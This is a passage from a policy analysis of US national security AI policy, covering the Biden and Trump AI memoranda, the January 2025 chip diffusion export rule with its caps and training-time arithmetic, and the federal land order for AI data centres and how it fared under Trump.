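In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former national security officials disagree somewhat about the size of the change. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, stresses that Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump has brought testing inside the security agencies. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Biden's text had already made agencies responsible for evaluating any AI they wanted for national security work and had ordered classified tests by the National Security Agency and the Energy Department.

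Civil liberties groups saw a larger loss. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC complains that Trump's text mentions constitutional rights but gives agencies little information on how to protect them. Biden's framework had at least listed specific prohibited uses. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), thinks Trump's June directives were more cautious than his earlier policy of giving AI companies a relatively free hand. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), one of those directives, an executive order signed three days before the new memorandum, set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. The order revived, in a narrower form, the voluntary testing of frontier models that had been one of the central ideas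 of Biden's memorandum.

Like Biden's memorandum, Trump's also does not mention AGI or give a date for more capable systems. It describes AI as "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history and orders faster adoption, more computing power for the agencies, and partnerships to protect companies from foreign theft, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy but gave their security agencies broadly similar orders, which supports the critics who say that such policies don't depend on a forecast of AGI. But Trump's officials could justify their orders by pointing to what AI was already doing in 2026. Biden's officials had to rely much more on what they thought was coming, because the military uses of frontier models were still mostly unproven in October 2024.

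## Whether the January 2025 chip rule depended on powerful AI being near

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most of the world could buy. The rule had much larger drawbacks than the memorandum, because it would reduce American companies' sales and offend friendly governments, so it is better evidence of what officials believed. Most of it would have made sense simply as protection against smuggling and the loss of an industry. But officials also decided to keep even trusted foreign companies about a year behind the best American ones, which is hard to explain unless they expected the next few years of AI to matter a great deal.

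### Who could buy chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could trade chips with each other freely. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The rule mainly changed things for everyone else, a middle group that included India, Israel, Singapore and 19 of NATO's 32 members.

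BIS (2025) capped each country in the middle group at 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the usual comparison at the time, scores 15,832, according to an estimate in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025). The cap was therefore equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. Once a country reached the cap, BIS would refuse further licences.

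Companies could escape their country's cap by applying for verified status. They had to meet strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains, and in some cases their government also had to give assurances to Washington. The White House stated the main limits as numbers of chips, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) added the rules on where companies could put them.

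| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company based in an allied country and buying for use there | None |
| Small buyer in the middle group | About 1,700 chips a year without a licence |
| All other unverified buyers in one middle-group country | About 50,000 chips in total, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement |
| Verified company from any country not under embargo | Up to 320,000 chips in each country over two years |
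| Verified company from the United States or an ally, building worldwide | No more than 7 per cent of its chips in any one middle-group country, and at least 75 per cent in allied countries |

American companies in the last row also had to keep at least half their chips in the United States. The rule covered chips made abroad with American technology, so a buyer could not avoid it by ordering from a factory in Taiwan.

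### The first controls on model weights

The rule also created the first American export controls on model weights. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's parent company was outside the allied group. American and allied companies could still store their own weights in most countries if the data centre was secure.

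Verified companies also needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the allied countries, or to rent out chips to an outside company for that purpose, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). A verified company in Brazil might therefore own enough hardware to train a frontier model and still need American approval to do it.

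No existing model had reached the threshold when the rule came out, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) points out. Officials wrote the rule for the next generation of models, as they had the 2023 reporting threshold.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models no more capable than the best open one. The threshold would therefore rise whenever anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, published a better open model. This suggests that the officials were mainly trying to protect an American lead. If they had thought AI above a certain level was too dangerous to spread at all, they would have wanted a fixed limit and worried much more about open models. The leaked draft justified the exemption on the grounds that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks", so the officials may have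 expected to reconsider it.

### Keeping foreign clusters a year behind

The passage that most suggests a race to powerful AI first became public in a leaked draft dated 10 December 2024. According to Transformer, BIS would keep the largest clusters it authorised for verified companies "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the largest it expected anyone to build for training.

The published rule kept the passage with small changes. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes the same phrase from the final text. The comparison there is with the cluster size BIS believed "will be needed to train the most advanced dual-use AI models". CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*, written on the day of the launch, also describes the 320,000-chip limit as about 12 months behind.

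Officials changed other numbers between the draft and the final rule. They changed the draft's country cap, which would have risen from about 32,000 chips in 2025 to 64,000 in 2027, and cut the maximum share of its chips that an allied company could put in one middle-group country from 10 to 7 per cent. They kept the one-year lag while still adjusting other details in the last month, so it was probably important to them.

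The draft's limits also reflect a forecast by BIS, but it was about how fast the industry's hardware would grow. The draft would have allowed a verified company about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2027, an eightfold rise. If each limit was a year behind the frontier, BIS expected the largest training cluster to have the equivalent of about 113,000 H100s in early 2025 and 900,000 in early 2027. The first figure is close to the 100,000-chip cluster that Elon Musk's xAI had recently built in Memphis.

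The draft included a rougher forecast of what AI could do. According to the draft, government technical experts agreed that "the next generation of models" would make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for example by helping non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Companies were already preparing to train those models, so this put the danger within a year or two. The opening of the published preamble, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is vaguer about timing, describing such threats as something models will enable "as the capabilities of these models continue to improve". The draft's sentence is the closest any of the team's policies came to a dated forecast of AI's abilities, though a model could help a terrorist make a weapon without being anywhere near AGI.

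### What 50,000 chips could train

A simple calculation shows which models the caps would have affected. The time needed to train a model is

training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Companies typically get less than half of a chip's top speed during training, because chips spend time waiting for data from each other, so the example uses 40 per cent. A cluster of 50,000 chips would then perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 2 × 10^19, operations a second. It would reach 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

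| Chips | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (country cap) | 58 days | 580 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 (cap with an agreement) | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 320,000 (verified company) | 9 days | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 900,000 (implied frontier in early 2027) | 3 days | 32 days | 320 days |

The country cap would barely have hindered the training of a 10^26 FLOP model, about the largest size anyone had attempted by January 2025. A model ten times larger would have been impractical because training it under the cap would have taken 580 days. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would have been about 11 times larger by the time that run finished than when it began, and the model would already have been out of date.

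These figures overstate what one buyer could do by assuming that a single company gets every chip the country is allowed and uses them all for one model. They also don't account for training with 8-bit numbers, which could roughly double a company's speed. With either adjustment, the cap would still mainly have limited the models of 2026 and later.

Better algorithms would have made the delay temporary. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train in 2025 would have an equivalent in 2027 that took about 1.1 × 10^26, and a country at its cap could train it in about 64 days. Whether a delay of perhaps two years was worth the harm to diplomatic relations depends on what officials thought would happen in that time.

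### What the officials had to believe

BIS did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the rule seems to rest on four premises:

1. Training a frontier model requires a very large cluster of advanced chips.
2. A country gains some control over AI when the clusters are on its territory.
3. A lead of about a year is worth a high price.
4. The next few years will be unusually important.

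The need for large clusters follows directly from the officials' theory of computing power, which doesn't depend on AGI. A paper from RAND, a research institute, describes compute as the "strategic leverage point" of the framework.

The location of data centres would also matter without AGI. A government can inspect a data centre on its soil, cut off its electricity or seize it in a crisis. American officials would not want a foreign ruler to have that power over systems their own armed forces relied on, just as they would not want all their ammunition factories abroad. But location gives less control over finished models, because a thief can copy the weights from anywhere. This is presumably why BIS combined the limits on chips with security standards for storing weights.

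A one-year lead is much harder to value without some belief about powerful AI. In most industries, the United States would gain little by keeping Poland or India a year behind, and it would lose a customer. AI might be different because a new model might find software weaknesses that take defenders a year to repair, or speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows into a large one. The software risk requires only very capable models, but such a speedup in research is close to the definition of superintelligence in Sullivan's eight worlds.

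The importance of the next few years depends most on when powerful AI arrives. Caps that lasted until the end of 2027 could decide who got it first if it arrived that year, but would make almost no difference if it arrived in 2040.

In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS said it chose the three-year period to give companies predictability and left later years open because the AI industry, security needs and geopolitics were all changing. An official who expected AI to improve steadily for decades could have given the same reasons.

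China's chip industry could also explain the hurry. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule was meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. That would have made the next few years important regardless of how capable AI became.

The underlying disagreement is over the length and goal of the competition. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles see a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years, but that the competition will be more like a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Strict caps make sense in a sprint, whereas a government in a marathon would want as many countries as possible to build on its technology. The White House tried to do both, since it also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". But the one-year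 lag suits a sprint, and it fits awkwardly with Sullivan's later advice to Americans that the competition has no finish line.

### Whether smuggling and offshoring were reason enough

The rule grew out of a practical problem unrelated to AGI. In 2023 the administration began requiring licences for chip sales to several countries outside China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because officials feared that Chinese organisations were renting chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies. The most prominent case was G42, an Emirati technology company that got Nvidia chips after selling its Chinese investments, removing its Huawei equipment and partnering with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the negotiations took months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials wanted a standard version of the deal they could offer everyone.

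Smuggling is a good reason for country caps, because a small country that orders far more chips than it can use may be passing them on. It is also a good reason for security standards and checks on customers. The fear of offshoring explains why American companies had to keep half of their chips in the United States. *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (Swanson, 2025) quotes Sullivan as saying he did not want AI training capacity to be "offshored like chips and batteries", industries that the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back.

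Neither reason fully explains the treatment of verified foreign companies. These companies would have passed the security checks, and a well-guarded data centre in Warsaw is no more likely to leak chips to China if it holds 400,000 than if it holds 300,000. A Polish company that builds in Poland isn't offshoring American jobs, and blocking it would lose Nvidia a sale. A limit meant only to reduce the damage if a trusted company turned out to be untrustworthy would not have needed to be linked to the American frontier. The ban on training the most advanced models is even harder to explain in these ways, since it restricts what a company does with chips it already has and BIS has judged secure.

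Smuggling and offshoring would have justified a rule, probably one with caps, but not every part of this one. To justify the rest, officials had to believe that the most advanced models would soon be unusually powerful. That is a belief in near-term powerful AI but not necessarily in AGI, since the published reasons were dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Officials may also have thought powerful AI by 2027 was unlikely but accepted the rule's drawbacks because the stakes were so high.

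### "Every minute counts"

At the rule's launch, a senior White House official told reporters that the country was in "a critical window". The official said estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of China's, and that "every minute counts from our perspective", according to Defense One (2025). The official seems to have expected the competition to be over soon.

The official also warned that if the Trump administration froze the controls, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up computing facilities in other countries, according to Axios' *Biden's last swing at AI chip rules* (2025). A buyer could stockpile a lot in a few months, so speed would have mattered even if powerful AI was decades away.

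The estimate of the American lead also ranged from six to 18 months, and the rule looks quite different at each end. If China was 18 months behind, verified companies in friendly countries could have had clusters ahead of what that lag implied for China. If China was six months behind, BIS would have been holding India's most trusted companies further back than China was. The comparison is rough, because the official was talking about the quality of models and BIS about the size of clusters. But it shows that the policy was much easier to defend to allies if the American lead was long.

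The rule's timetable was less urgent than the official's language. Export Compliance Daily reported that Sullivan said agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to write it. Companies then had 120 days before most of the rule applied to them, and a year to meet some of the security standards. This is weak evidence that officials did not think the matter was urgent, because they had to bargain with several departments and could not ask an industry to rebuild its compliance systems immediately.

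The officials who spoke under their own names gave more ordinary reasons. Alan Estevez, who oversaw BIS, said that AI "will only grow more powerful". This is firmer than the memorandum's "may" but gives no date. Sullivan compared AI to chips and batteries. These are public justifications, which may not explain the one-year lag. But the named officials could have said that AGI was coming, and none of their remarks at the launch depends on that claim.

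### Objections from Nvidia, Oracle and Ted Cruz

Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, objected most fiercely. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, called the proposal the worst government technology idea in history, worse than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the government listen in. He thought the proposal would hand most of the world's advanced AI business to China. He argued that the caps were so low that Huawei could supply the rest of the demand with help from Chinese subsidies, as it had with 5G mobile networks.

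Biden's officials had discussed this danger for a year and thought China could not yet export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was still smuggling in Western chips for use at home. Transformer cites the researcher Konstantin Pilz's finding that none of the 50 leading AI clusters used Chinese chips. The officials' argument was convincing for 2025 but would weaken each year as Chinese factories improved.

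Oracle's objection is therefore stronger the later powerful AI arrives, because countries annoyed by the caps would have more time to switch suppliers. Someone who expected AI to develop slowly had good reason to agree with Oracle, even with no financial stake in the company.

In a statement quoted by the Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI*, Nvidia said that the rules would do nothing for American security and were only "cloaked in the guise" of a measure against China. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, also said they would weaken American competitiveness. The claim about security is overstated, because Chinese companies could rent or smuggle chips through third countries. But Nvidia was right that most of the buyers facing the caps were not Chinese.

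Sullivan later answered the complaint about lost sales by pointing to Nvidia's record. The company had said in 2022 that the first controls would cost it a great deal, but its market value then rose from under $400 billion to several trillion. This shows that the controls on China didn't ruin Nvidia, but the diffusion rule covered most of the world.

Other companies viewed the rule more favourably, and they stood to gain from it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that the company could meet the security standards, and the rule would have made large American cloud companies the main route to advanced chips for much of the world. Anthropic told the government that the framework could extend America's lead in "powerful AI". As a developer of closed models, it would have gained from a rule that held back foreign competitors.

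Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the rule was an attempt "to try and jam President Trump" and would crush American leadership in semiconductors. Raimondo replied in effect that the next administration would make the final decision, since the 120-day comment period ran well into its term and she fully expected changes. Officials said they had also consulted Trump's team. Cruz still had a fair point about the timing, because a policy meant to govern three years of world trade would have been more secure if the administration enforcing it had agreed to it first. The disagreement wasn't simply partisan, since the House committee on China, which also had a Republican majority, urged Biden to go ahead.

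A few days later, The Diplomat argued that the caps were already unworkable, because DeepSeek had trained an excellent model with just over 2,000 chips. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could have repeated the V3 training run in about two days. But BIS intended to let middle-group countries build good models and to stop them only from building the best ones, so DeepSeek had shown that a capped country could do what the rule already allowed. A model somewhat behind the frontier might still be dangerous enough to make the lead unimportant, for example if it helped someone plan a biological attack.

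### The rescission and the six-month lead

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The caps never took practical effect, so it is unknown whether they would have protected the American lead or driven customers to Huawei.

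Trump's officials later relaxed the older controls on China as well. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan told Tina Nguyen that his team "did not factor in the possibility" of the United States rolling back its own controls. He said this may have been "a failure of imagination on my part", and explained that Biden's administration had expanded a policy followed by Trump's first administration. He was talking about the controls on China, since Raimondo had openly expected changes to the diffusion rule.

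The admission is believable because it is embarrassing. It also shows a weakness in the planning. Nearly all of the January 2025 rule's benefit would have come between 2025 and 2027, when none of the officials who wrote it would be in office. If those years were going to be decisive, what Trump would do mattered at least as much as how many chips India could buy.

In the same interview, The Verge reports that Sullivan organised a Situation Room exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might develop, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". If the date is right, he was treating AGI as something to plan for well before he said so publicly. But the description is Nguyen's, and the results are classified. An official would also order an exercise like this if AGI were only a planning assumption.

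The Trump administration later returned to export controls on frontier AI for a different reason. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials apparently feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use Fable's hacking abilities. Unlike the Biden team's controls, which were written for models that did not exist yet, the order responded to one that people were already using. The premise that frontier models would soon need special treatment looks much better after this episode than it did in January 2025, though the episode doesn't settle whether a cap on chips was a good way to provide it.

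At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan estimated a six-month lead over China, which was at the bottom of the range that the White House official had given in January 2025. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke at the same event as Sullivan, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The lead may have shrunk, but the two estimates overlap and come from different people who didn't explain their methods.

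Sullivan credited most of the remaining lead to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said China made only about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raised its effective share to nearly 40 per cent. He had a policy record to defend, and both numbers are rough. But if they are close to right, China was getting most of its AI computing power through gaps that the diffusion rule was meant to close, and an official with no opinion about AGI would have had good reason to close them.

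## Whether the energy and data-centre orders were a bet on powerful AI

The Biden administration also tried to help American companies build the data centres and power plants that larger AI models would need. Its main step, an order of 14 January 2025, offered federal land for data centres and aimed to have them at full capacity by the end of 2027. That date fits an expectation of powerful AI before 2029. But the companies would have paid for nearly everything, so an official could support the plan without being confident that powerful AI was coming.

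### The September 2024 meeting

On 12 September 2024, senior officials met the leaders of AI, chip, data-centre and electricity companies at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, as did the heads of the power companies AES and Exelon. The White House (2024) list of participants includes 18 officials, among them Sullivan, Buchanan and Chhabra, but also the energy secretary, the national economic adviser and two senior climate advisers.

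The official account of the meeting covers clean energy, permits and jobs for pipefitters and electrical workers. It calls leadership in AI vital to national security but doesn't mention AGI or how capable AI might become.

Afterwards the White House set up a task force on data centres, led jointly by the National Economic Council, the NSC and Bruce Reed's office. The Energy Department created a team to help data-centre owners find loans, grants and tax credits. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building on wetlands, looked for existing permits that could speed up construction. According to the White House (2024), the task force met power companies and software firms on 29 October to discuss how to connect clean energy to the grid faster. Anyone on the security staff who expected AGI therefore had to share control of the policy with colleagues who had other goals.

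OpenAI was openly trying to build something like AGI, and after the September meeting it gave officials a document on the benefits of building 5-gigawatt data centres in several states, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout*. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. In *Fortune*, Meyer (2024) linked the request to OpenAI's ambition to build AI as intelligent as people, and reported that experts doubted anyone could supply so much power.

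### "Tens or even hundreds of gigawatts"

The October 2024 memorandum directed the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits, approvals and incentives for AI data centres and their power plants, transmission lines and fibre links. Its text set no deadline or amount of power for this work, and required it to be consistent with the country's climate goals. The memorandum also gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on federated AI, which spreads computing over several locations. If companies could train frontier models that way, they would need fewer enormous sites.

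Sullivan was more specific when he presented the memorandum, warning that the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" to the grid in the next few years. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At that rate, 20 gigawatts would supply 15 million homes and 200 gigawatts 150 million, about as many as the United States has.

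This wide range matches the spread of expert opinion Sullivan had described earlier in the speech. If AI progress levelled off, the country might need only tens of gigawatts to run existing kinds of models for more users, while continued exponential progress could require hundreds. He did not say which was more likely. Even the low end was a lot to build in a few years, so he took rapid growth seriously. But new power plants would also have been useful for factories and electric cars if AI fell short of expectations.

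### The terms of the January 2025 order

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three suitable sites on their land by 28 February 2025 and to announce the winning developers by 30 June. The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and reaching full capacity by 31 December 2027.

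Biden reserved the sites for "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its time. This definition is relative, like the memorandum's definition of a frontier model. Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do at the sites.

Developers would have to obtain enough new clean power to match the whole data centre's electricity use hour by hour, so a company could not offset gas burned at night with spare solar power sold at noon. It would need batteries, nuclear or geothermal power, or a gas plant that captured at least 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide.

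The security terms went further than the memorandum. Developers that wanted federal land would have to follow federal standards for protecting model weights and equipment, disclose their investors, and limit the role of any investor the departments considered a security risk. They would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on assessing the models they developed or ran there, whereas safety testing was voluntary under the memorandum. The government would get access to the models for national security work on terms at least as good as market rates.

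Developers would pay for all of this, including the environmental reviews, new transmission lines, a market rent and the eventual removal of the buildings. Officials had to consider 16 criteria when choosing among developers, and part of one criterion was whether the applicant had a plan for AI's risks to workers. Klein had complained that the administration had little to offer on jobs, and this clause probably would not have changed his mind.

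### How much electricity a training site needs

Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts at full load. Its share of the surrounding computer equipment, networking and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. The power a site needs is therefore

number of chips × 1.4 kilowatts

A cluster of 100,000 chips, like xAI's in Memphis, needs 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt site could power just over 3.5 million chips. OpenAI's document assumed about two million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which is reasonable because newer chips use more power and do more work.

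Cooling and other overheads can greatly reduce the power left for computing at this scale. Engineers measure them by dividing a site's total power by the power that reaches the computers. Biden's order set a goal of getting this ratio below 1.1 on federal sites, which would leave more than 4.5 of the 5 gigawatts for computing. A ratio of 1.5 would leave about 3.3 gigawatts.

The White House described the federal sites only as "gigawatt-scale" in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Chhabra gave the 5-gigawatt figure, saying that leading developers would want data centres that large for training "by around 2028", Parvini (2025) reported in *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

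At 40 per cent of their top speed, 3.5 million H100s would perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, or about 1.1 × 10^28 in 90 days. That is roughly 550 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would reach 3.7 × 10^28 operations in 2028. A 5-gigawatt site could almost match that with chips about three times as efficient as the H100. Chhabra was in effect predicting that companies would keep scaling up for at least three more years.

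A 1.8-gigawatt project that the Energy Department announced in 2026 will cost more than $100 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt site would cost about $280 billion. Companies planning to spend that much probably expected more from AI than a slightly better chatbot, but Chhabra could report their plans accurately without sharing their expectations.

### What the dates imply

A site that reached full capacity on the last day of 2027 could start its first full-sized training run in January 2028. After 90 days of training and a few months of refinement and testing, the model would be ready in the second half of that year. Buchanan expected powerful AI by the end of Trump's term, on 20 January 2029, so the sites would have produced about one generation of models by then. The order allowed them to start earlier at partial capacity.

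The timetable is close to what an official with Buchanan's forecast would have chosen. If powerful AI were coming in 2026, the sites would have opened too late to help the United States build it first, and if it were coming in 2040, there would have been little reason to rush. But someone with no view on AGI could have chosen the same date based on how quickly a large data centre could be built. The order also called for a list of sites where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centres by the end of 2035, so its drafters were planning for the following decade too.

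The clean-power rule is a better reason to doubt that the drafters thought the deadline was critical. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published with the order, reported that new transmission lines took about four years on average. Power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited five years between requesting a grid connection and starting to operate. A developer chosen in June 2025 would have had 30 months. The departments were supposed to favour sites near spare grid capacity, but requiring new clean power around the clock would still have made the deadline harder to meet. Officials who believed that national security depended on having these sites before 2029 would have been strongly tempted to allow gas for the first few years. The drafters must have thought the climate goals were worth some risk of delay.

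The same assessment suggests that belief in near-term powerful AI wasn't shared across the White House. It cites estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points a year over the next decade. Even the top figure would leave workers only about 16 per cent more productive after ten years than they would have been without AI, which is hard to reconcile with AI doing most mental work by 2029. The White House was only summarising outside economists' estimates, but someone who expected AGI soon would probably have mentioned that the true figure could be far higher.

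The order also cost the government very little. The government would have supplied land and staff time and collected rent, and if AI progress had stalled, the companies and their investors would have taken most of the loss. Support for such a cheap measure is weak evidence that officials confidently expected powerful AI, and the costlier diffusion rule is much better evidence.

### Jobs, climate, the grid and lobbying

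Concern for jobs explains some of the order's terms, such as its preference for prevailing wages and union agreements, but not its purpose. Data centres employ few people once they open. The $100 billion project is expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, so a president who mainly wanted jobs could have found a much better use for federal land.

Climate policy explains the clean-power rule. Biden wanted a pollution-free power sector by 2035, and companies were going to build data centres anyway, so his climate advisers had good reason to make the new sites an early market for geothermal and nuclear power. But climate policy doesn't explain the decision to have the sites, because nobody would create several gigawatts of new electricity demand to reduce emissions.

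Grid shortages are a more convincing explanation. The White House expected data centres to use between 7 and 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 per cent in 2023, and more than 2,500 gigawatts of power and storage projects were waiting to connect to the grid. Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, told Parvini that easier connections would be useful to the next administration whatever its priorities. Data centres accounted for only about a third of the expected growth in demand, and new factories and electric vehicles accounted for the rest. But grid shortages don't explain why Biden reserved the federal sites for companies training the most advanced AI models. Officials must have thought frontier training was especially important, though wanting to keep a strategic industry in the country would have been reason enough.

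The main evidence for lobbying is the 5-gigawatt figure. OpenAI asked for data centres of that size in September 2024, and four months later Chhabra said developers would want 5 gigawatts. The White House also admitted that it knew little about companies' private plans, and noted that the leading developers' internal forecasts of power use were higher than the public ones. The figure therefore probably came from the industry, directly or indirectly. But OpenAI would not have asked for hourly clean power, an agreement with the AI Safety Institute or a duty to pay every cost. The companies seem to have had more influence on how much growth officials expected than on the terms officials offered. If the companies also persuaded officials that powerful AI was close, lobbying would be the source of that belief rather than an alternative explanation for the orders.

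### The federal sites under Trump

Trump left the infrastructure order in place for his first six months in office. In April 2025 his Energy Department invited ideas for data centres on 16 of its sites. Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traced the plan to Biden's order. The department kept Biden's timetable, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027 (Department of Energy, 2025). The law firm Perkins Coie called the department's request for ideas "largely consistent" with Biden's order.

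This supports critics who say the policy didn't depend on a forecast of AGI, because a new administration with different views on climate and regulation chose the same dates. But the new officials may have continued work already under way. The department's contact for the request, Neelesh Nerurkar, had attended the September 2024 meeting as an energy adviser in Biden's White House. The new officials may also have expected powerful AI soon. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project".

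On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order and replaced it with his own. The new order dropped the clean-energy rules, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. In the White House text, Trump also directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for data-centre projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Biden had asked agencies to consider loans for the federal sites, but had put much more emphasis on developers covering their own costs.

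That month the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The department hoped to have partners by the end of 2025, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. Finding partners for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, took until July 2026.

| Step | Biden's target | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
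| Identify the site | 28 February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Invite proposals | 31 March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Announce the developer | 30 June 2025 | 29 July 2026 |
| Finish the site | 31 December 2027 | 2031 |

The investment firm Brookfield will run the 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). State regulators still had to approve the power agreement.

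Other sites had mixed results. The department announced a similar project in March 2026 at Portsmouth in Ohio, another former uranium plant. In July the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which would use gas at first and nuclear power later. The selection was not a final award. The department had also invited proposals for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but by late August it was not accepting any and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Local opposition to data centres was growing nationwide, and officials saw federal land partly as a way around it, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

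Paducah will be finished at least two years after Buchanan's deadline, so if powerful AI arrives by January 2029, companies will almost certainly have trained it somewhere else. The project is behind Biden's timetable even though it is allowed to use gas, which suggests that his clean-power rule was not the timetable's only weakness. The Energy Department chose a developer 13 months later than Biden had planned, but most of the delay comes from construction, which his order expected to take two years and which will probably take more than four.

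## The concern that AI was being built outside government

In his October 2024 speech, Jake Sullivan listed private companies' leading role in developing AI as the third thing that set it apart, after its speed and uncertainty. Many of the great technological advances of the previous 80 years had grown out of public research, funding and purchasing, which gave officials early influence over them. Officials had much less influence over recent AI.

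Sullivan did not want to move AI development into government. He called private innovation America's "special sauce" and was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training models. He also wanted American companies to beat Huawei in foreign markets. But he thought the government still had to protect competition, privacy and civil rights, and stop people from using AI against the country. He described this as a "healthy tension" that the government was fully capable of managing, though he sounded less sure three months later.

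### What Sullivan told Axios

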